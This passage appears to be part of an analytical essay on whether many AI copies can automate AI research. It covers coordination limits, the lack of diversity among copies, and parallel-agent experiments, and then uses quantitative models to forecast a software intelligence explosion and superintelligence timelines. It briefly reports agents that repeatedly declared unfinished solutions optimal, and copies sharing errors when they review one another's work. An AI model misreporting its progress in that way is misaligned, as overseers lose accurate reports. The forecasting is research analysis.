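Trammell's other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers need to divide the work without overlap, learn from one another's results, move to promising work and combine their findings. New copies should be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same information and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects the change from human to AI researchers to raise this limit a great deal once, but not to remove it.

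Running many research projects at once requires deciding which to continue, which to stop and which results need criticism. In *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a system that runs projects in more than ten scientific fields, an AI dispatcher makes these decisions and has run for a month without human intervention. But people still set the standards and decide which results matter. More projects require more of this human judgement, so running many copies can increase the demand for scarce experts.

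Copies that can talk to one another can still duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two agents added the same feature to the same version of a program and got the same score. They then overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

### A hundred Einsteins

Copies of a model share their weights, so they may tend to have the same ideas. This could limit their progress even if each were as intelligent as Einstein. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins working on it than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein resisted parts of the theory that Bohr defended, and a hundred people who shared his objections would have had less to argue about.

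There is some evidence of this in current agents. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents tasked with improving a model through further training converged on the same training dataset. *Athanor* compares this to an "idea basin", a small region of ideas that an agent keeps returning to. It also cites research in which agents with the same model, software and context behaved alike. In the alignment study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, nearly all the methods that copies proposed for reducing flattery built on one published technique.

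Copies can make the same errors too. Zhang and colleagues report a run in which several agents tried to speed up a piece of chip software with a budget of a billion tokens. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens. After that, the agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal, and they used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions. This may have been partly because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop. Kirgis and colleagues also found that their two research agents, working on different projects, both dropped good hypotheses after weak tests.

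Shared errors are especially harmful when copies check one another's work. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If they all miss the same errors, one in ten gets through, just as it would with a single reviewer.

Most of this evidence doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from shared weights. Agents that read one another's notes copy one another, as people do, and agents with the same instructions and tools would probably behave somewhat alike even if their weights differed. Separate copies of one model can also get quite different results. In an experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), copies of the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored an average of 52 out of 100 on one machine-learning task, with a standard deviation of 12.

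Trammell considers the lack of diversity among copies a severe limitation today, but he predicts that further training and continual learning will eventually make a team of AI models more diverse than a human team. His reason is that companies can change artificial neural networks far more easily than human brains. Using different prompts, as Anthropic did with its nine research agents, is a simpler way to add diversity, but it doesn't change the model's underlying judgement.

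Making the copies more diverse could be worthwhile even if it made the average copy worse. If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Increasing the spread by a fifth would raise the best attempt by half of the original standard deviation, so the best attempt would still improve if the average fell by less than that. To benefit, the company would need to be good at identifying the best attempt, because greater diversity would also produce more bad ones.

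### From one agent to a hundred

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, by Wang and colleagues, comes closest to directly testing how many copies can usefully work on one problem. Up to 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B worked for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up chip software and writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt. Some copies worked alone, and others worked in teams that shared a forum.

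When the copies worked alone and only the best result counted, the benefit of adding more soon shrank. Twenty copies achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved, depending on the task. When 100 copies were split into teams of ten, the best team scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 copies working alone. On the proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the best copy working alone.

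Wang and colleagues tested single teams of up to 100 copies on four tasks, and on all four, scores fell when the team grew from 64 copies to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 copies that never communicated.

The forum posts suggest why. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly through a small team, but it can leave a large team working on a single approach. Separate teams can pursue different approaches, and the company can keep the best result.

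The decline beyond 64 copies may be due more to the forum than to the copies. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index showed only the newest posts and the ones an agent hadn't read. Wang and colleagues also had only one to five runs for each team size above ten. A better forum might move the peak, as parallelization technology is supposed to do in Trammell's model.

The same study has some of the best evidence on whether many weaker copies can replace a better model. A team of ten Qwen copies cost about as much as one or two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. When both had a budget equal to five Sol runs, the Qwen teams did better than Sol on four of the eight tasks that Wang and colleagues compared. On the proof task, one Sol run beat one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams reached 52.0, while five Sol runs reached 47.9 at the same total cost. Running Sol more times added little because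 its results varied little between runs.

The weaker copies therefore replaced the better model about half the time, partly because they could work together. But on every task, a program could identify the best result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best team would become a separate problem without such a program, and much of AI research lacks one.

### When coordination makes things worse

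*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of work suit a team by comparing single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, because the agents could look through different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

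In one of the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, put the materials in place and made the object. A team divided the steps among three agents, two of which did unnecessary work, and spent much of its budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that the single agent already got right more than 45% of the time, because there was less room for improvement to offset the overhead of coordination.

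Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps. This is a fair comparison for a fixed amount of computing, but it understates what a company with spare chips could gain by adding agents. The AI models are from 2025 or earlier, and the statistical model fitted to the results explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The general finding is still plausible, because splitting up a chain of dependent steps adds messages without letting any step start sooner.

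Other studies found that coordination costs rise with the number of agents. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 agents to 20 reduced efficiency per agent for every model, including a drop from 44.6% to 18.4% for OpenAI's o3. Total output still generally rose for the competent models. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency per agent first rose as the team grew, then fell because of coordination costs. To reduce these costs, it proposes giving agents specialised roles and restricting who communicates with whom.

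### Whether better organisation helps

Agents avoid much of this overhead when someone has already divided the work well. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams with tasks assigned in advance generally sped up as the scaling laws for ordinary parallel computing predict. Assigning research tasks in advance is hard because nobody yet knows what will work.

Zhang and colleagues used an AI "Advisor" to assign experiments to parallel workers. A program recorded every experiment and gave the Advisor an up-to-date summary. When the researchers removed the assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens, so avoiding this duplication took little compute.

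Going from one worker to 15 cut the time needed by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3. If the results were equally good, the exponent λ would be about 0.7. On one task, the larger groups did finish almost level with the smallest after using the same number of tokens, though they were far behind a quarter of the way through. But the best number of workers varied between tasks, and a λ measured with 15 workers may not hold for 15,000.

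Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that on three tasks, teams in which a manager agent assigned all the work did worse than both ordinary teams and copies working alone. The workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the program stored the findings and the Advisor only had to choose the next experiments. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the comparison suggests that a manager helps only if it doesn't become a bottleneck.

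An apparent limit on the number of agents can also be a limit on how long each one works well. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent on three of four tasks, but their progress slowed as their sessions grew longer. Communication between agents didn't prevent the slowdown. On one task, a team that periodically discarded its old sessions finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. Wang and colleagues similarly found that on the machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score by less than a point, while adding a second agent for the same six hours raised it by 5.4 points.

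More agents can save a lot of time when tests are slow but can run in parallel. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot for testing training methods, and the agents could copy successful methods from one another. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that worked. But each new agent came with its own equipment, whereas extra copies at an AI company would have to share a limited supply of experiment compute.

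### The experiment Trammell proposed

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed period. Researchers could see how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

No published study appears to have done this by November 2026. Wang and colleagues used enough agents, but not on NanoGPT. Two studies used far fewer agents on nanochat, a similar small language model. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* found no gain from running four agents in parallel. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents organised themselves into three teams, working on the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. They found seven improvements in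 different parts of the training program, and *AutoScientists* attributes the teams' advantage over a single agent to this parallel search. Dividing the problem may explain why the two studies' results differed, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

The experiment would also have to distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A hundred agents might make less than ten times as much progress as ten agents simply because they had already found the easy improvements. A fairer test would compare a hundred agents working for one day with ten agents working for ten days. Both groups would do the same total work, so if the larger group made less progress, the likely cause would be duplication, poor coordination or steps that had to wait for earlier results. The smaller group would have to stay productive for ten days, though,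 and today's agents often stall long before that.

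## What this implies for the speed of takeoff

Even a company with perfectly organised AI copies as good as its best researchers could make slower progress over time, because each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. With no shortage of experts, the speed of takeoff would depend on whether AI improved faster than the remaining problems got harder. Eth and Davidson reduce this case to a single number in their analysis for Forethought.

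### When AI does all the research

The number r is how many times AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking, by running more copies or better ones. If r is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles the AI labour, so the next doubling of software comes sooner. If r is below 1, the labour grows more slowly than the research needed for each doubling, so the next one takes longer. With a fixed stock of chips and no human researchers, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

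The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month, as Forethought does in its own examples.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings completed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 3 |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 8 |
| 1 | The same | 12 |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 20 |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Any number, within about 3.4 months |

These figures ignore duplicated work and physical limits, which must eventually push r down to zero. Still, they suggest that whether r is just above or just below 1 matters less at first than the word "explosion" implies. At an r of 0.9, progress is slowing, yet software would improve about 250-fold in a year. At 0.7, it would improve about 30-fold, which Forethought very roughly compares to what the most capable AI systems now gain in a year from software, chips and extra spending combined.

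To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought and Tadepalli collect these estimates:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision (three estimates) | 1.2, 1.26, 1.4 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | – |
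| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values below 1. Forethought's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4, higher than the estimate for computer vision, because improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, and because measures of efficiency don't capture new abilities.

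Forethought then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose stock of chips stops growing, because all the historical estimates come from years when researchers had more computing power every year. They could run more experiments, and at each new scale they could find easy improvements that nobody had been able to look for before. The middle of the new range is 1 on a logarithmic scale, so the range favours neither outcome. Forethought still considered a software intelligence explosion at least "decently likely" if nobody acted to prevent it.

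Long training runs would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The company can use a factor of three to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. If each run took two-thirds as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into six months.

### Before AI can do everything

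Tadepalli studies the period when people still have to do some of the research. In his model, better technology helps in two ways. It increases efficiency, which is how much work a chip can do on tasks AI has already learned, and it increases capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all. If A is the level of technology:

AI labour per chip = c A^η

human-only share of tasks = A^(−μ)

The constant c sets the scale. A 1% rise in A gives the company η% more AI labour and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. With the numbers of chips and people fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

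λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

As before, λ is the duplication exponent, β the difficulty of finding new ideas, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

The condition on η requires AI labour to grow fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty. Otherwise, learning new tasks only spreads the same AI labour over more kinds of work. The condition on μ requires the human-only share to shrink fast enough, because the tasks that only people can do limit what additional AI labour can achieve. Rapid progress on one side can't make up for slow progress on the other, because the slower side eventually determines the growth rate.

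In this model, an explosion can happen even though some work always requires humans, as long as the amount of that work shrinks quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, each doubling of cumulative research has to eliminate about 24% of the remaining human-only work, or half if tasks can't substitute for one another at all.

### Tadepalli's calibration

Tadepalli turns each condition into a number like r, which has to exceed 1. He calls them efficiency returns and capability returns.

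The efficiency returns are the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 as continuous growth rates. The ratio is 1.07, so a 6% reduction would bring it down to the threshold.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimated rate of 1.17, which Tadepalli derives from the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions after removing the effect of better hardware. Two estimates based on training costs are 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for image recognition. The last estimate, 0.09, counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing. The efficiency returns would rise to 1.36 using the price data alone and fall to 0.1 using the lowest estimate alone.

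He estimates the capability returns by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with data on how long research tasks take, and gets 3.45, well above the threshold. To see how uncertain these numbers are, he draws the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| | Main estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
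| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on ranges he chose and on a model that may be wrong, and the data come from years when people did nearly all the research. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Someone who trusted a different source for efficiency growth could reasonably get a very different percentage.

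He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, since it is the lower of the two numbers in 80% of the draws. If so, slow growth in AI labour is more likely to stop a takeoff than the shortage of human experts is. This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of 3.45, and it concerns the long run. A company could satisfy both conditions and still spend years waiting for its experts.

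### Whether expert work is just longer work

Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task that takes a skilled person up to a certain time, called the model's time horizon, and no task that takes longer. Under this assumption, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't do before.

Forecasting AI progress by task length treats an expert's work as ordinary work that takes longer. But choosing between two research proposals takes much less time than 40 hours of experiments, and the best models beat human experts on TasteVal but were only slightly better than chance at choosing proposals. A senior researcher may need ten minutes to see that a project is pointless, while a junior one may need a week to clean its data, so a forecast based on length implies that AI should learn the senior researcher's task first.

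The data on task lengths are also thin. Tadepalli uses 96 tasks from METR's tests that have human completion times. Only 15 of them took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. He uses those 15 to estimate how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. If he instead includes every task over one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. The capability returns then fall from 3.45 to about 1.4, or to about 0.5 if tasks also can't substitute for one another.

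METR also chose these tasks to test AI, and it says that, unlike real work, they have automatic scores and a clear scope. Tasks longer than eight hours make up 37% of the working time in Tadepalli's sample, so by his method a model with an eight-hour horizon could do 63% of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Yet Anthropic rated only 26% of its research as led by Claude in August 2026, and none as fully automated.

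Tadepalli could reply that he only needs to know how fast the human-only share is shrinking, not how large it is now. That is fair if models' time horizon on real research is always a fixed fraction of what METR measures, such as a tenth. It fails if some expert tasks don't get easier for AI as its horizon grows. Anthropic has data that could help settle this. It sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far each was automated, but it has published only the totals.

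The model also leaves out experiment compute and superhuman research taste, both of which matter for experts. Without experiment compute, the model's AI researchers never wait for chips to test their ideas, so takeoff could be slower than the model predicts. Tadepalli's range for the growth of research inputs does extend to a figure that counts experiment compute, and with that figure the efficiency returns would be 0.8. Takeoff could also be faster than predicted, because the model gives no special role to superhuman research taste. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, and price data for science questions would not show the improvement.

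### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable, so they don't have to say which tasks AI can do. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

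(returns to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research inputs have also grown about threefold. For the last number they use 6.5, the increase in ECI when effective training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

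Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time, there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

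The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because faster staff don't speed up everything research needs. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

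The threshold is just as uncertain. One cited estimate, which includes every stage of development, puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the returns to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the present 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies lower returns and a higher threshold.

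Their model also includes an exchange rate between better copies and more copies. From older studies of how developers can trade training compute for running costs, they estimate that gaining one ECI point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, a company still using Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need 11 to 120 times as many copies to match one using Opus 4.8. Like the growth equation, this assumes that enough weak copies can do anything a strong one can. If they can't, each point of capability is worth more than estimated, and companies may be closer to the threshold than the calculation suggests.

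Even if a company crosses the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a company's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient doesn't quite double overall efficiency. Some improvements also have limits, since software that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become only twice as fast.

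Acceleration could be narrow rather than broad. AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms, where tests are quick, without getting much better at work that is hard to check. It would then speed up the kind of research it was already good at, while people with judgement remained scarce.

### The taste-only singularity

In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, taste can drive takeoff by itself. An AI with better taste learns more from the same experiments, and the company uses what it learns to build a more capable AI with even better taste. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the last, even if the company gets no more chips or AI labour. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

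Whether a taste-only singularity happens depends largely on how much taste improves as AI becomes more capable, which forecasters had to guess until recently. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply that taste doubles about every 8 ECI points, and they lead to a taste-only singularity in 51% of simulations. In TasteVal, taste has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put that figure into the model, the share rose to 88%.

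| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Taste doubles every | About 8 ECI points | 4.6 ECI points |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The results depend on the recent trend continuing and on taste improving as quickly in frontier research as in experiments on a single chip. They also depend on models improving at the same rate at choosing problems, where they have done much worse.

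The 95% interval for the new figure runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's guess of about 8. TasteVal makes a faster trend more plausible but doesn't rule out his guess. Before December 2025, taste doubled only every 15.7 points, and a return to that rate would make a taste-only singularity much less likely than Kokotajlo's settings imply.

On this route to takeoff, a few very good copies help more than many mediocre ones, but the company still needs worthwhile experiments to choose from. As improvements become harder to find with a fixed amount of compute, even perfect choices of experiment will yield less.

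Jaffe and Sherburn also add taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model. Their calculation amounts to this:

gain per ECI point = 0.151 × (share of spending on experiments) + γ × (share of spending on AI researchers)

Progress sustains itself if the gain exceeds 0.154. Taste doubles every 4.6 points, which contributes 0.151 to the calculation. The other term, γ, measures how much a more capable model improves the work of AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.2 and a fully automated company splits its research budget equally between experiments and running AI researchers, the gain is the average of 0.151 and 0.2, or about 0.18, which is enough for progress to sustain itself.

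If the company splits its budget equally between experiments, AI researchers and people, the gain falls to about 0.12, and it stays just below the threshold even with γ at 0.3. Money spent on people doesn't contribute to the loop, because people don't improve when the company releases a better model. The calculation assumes that a company's spending on each input reflects how much its research depends on that input. If that is right, a few irreplaceable experts with very high salaries could keep a largely automated company below the threshold.

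### Acceleration so far

In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Nobody has tested whether this acceleration would continue without additional chips and people, so the estimate doesn't show that progress can sustain itself.

Companies have added chips and staff very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Some of the acceleration must come from these additions. To separate the effects, outsiders would need to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies and how research budgets are divided between people, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research.

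In a METR survey in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark's forecast is compatible with the survey's, since an AI could replace the people who build models without making progress three times as fast. But METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the superforecasters' 8% may have been too low.

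### Delay, prevention and a sudden end

A shortage of expert judgement delays takeoff if AI learns the experts' tasks gradually. Both of Tadepalli's conditions can hold while AI is learning them, because the limit on research output rises as the work left to people shrinks.

If AI never learns some of these tasks, the shortage prevents endless acceleration. Suppose people always have to do 5% of the research. If σ is 0.61 and every researcher can do that 5%, output can never exceed about 2,200 times what people would produce alone. If only today's experts can do it, and they already spend all their time on it, the maximum is about 110 times. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, progress could still become about 47 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second. Even a permanent shortage would therefore allow a very fast takeoff, unless tasks are much worse substitutes for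 each other than a σ of 0.61 implies. If σ were 0, output could reach at most 20 times the human-only level in the first case and could not increase in the second.

A long delay can also prevent a fast takeoff altogether, because research continues in the meantime and uses up the easier improvements. Forethought argues that the sooner AI can do all the research, the more likely it is that r will still be above 1 when that happens. If experts remain necessary for another fifteen years, AI may replace them only after most of the gains available on existing chips have been made.

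But a delay can also make takeoff more abrupt. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks, σ is 0.61, and the company has 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour. Its output is about 207 times the human-only level. If a new model can then do the remaining tasks too, output rises nearly fivefold, to about 1,000 times the human-only level. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast.

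If that model arrives later, when the company has 10,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, the jump in output is much larger. Just before it arrives, output is only about 315 times the human-only level, because the extra copies have mostly been waiting for people. Output then rises to about 10,000 times that level, and progress becomes 5.6 times as fast almost at once. At Tadepalli's estimated rate of efficiency growth, raising the ratio of AI to human labour from 1,000 to 10,000 on the same chips would take about two and a half years.

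The actual size of the jump would depend on experiment compute, which this calculation leaves out, and on whether the new model could do the experts' work with little enough compute to run in large numbers. If r were below 1 by then, the burst would gradually fade, but even at an r of 0.7, the table above gives five doublings of AI software in the first year.
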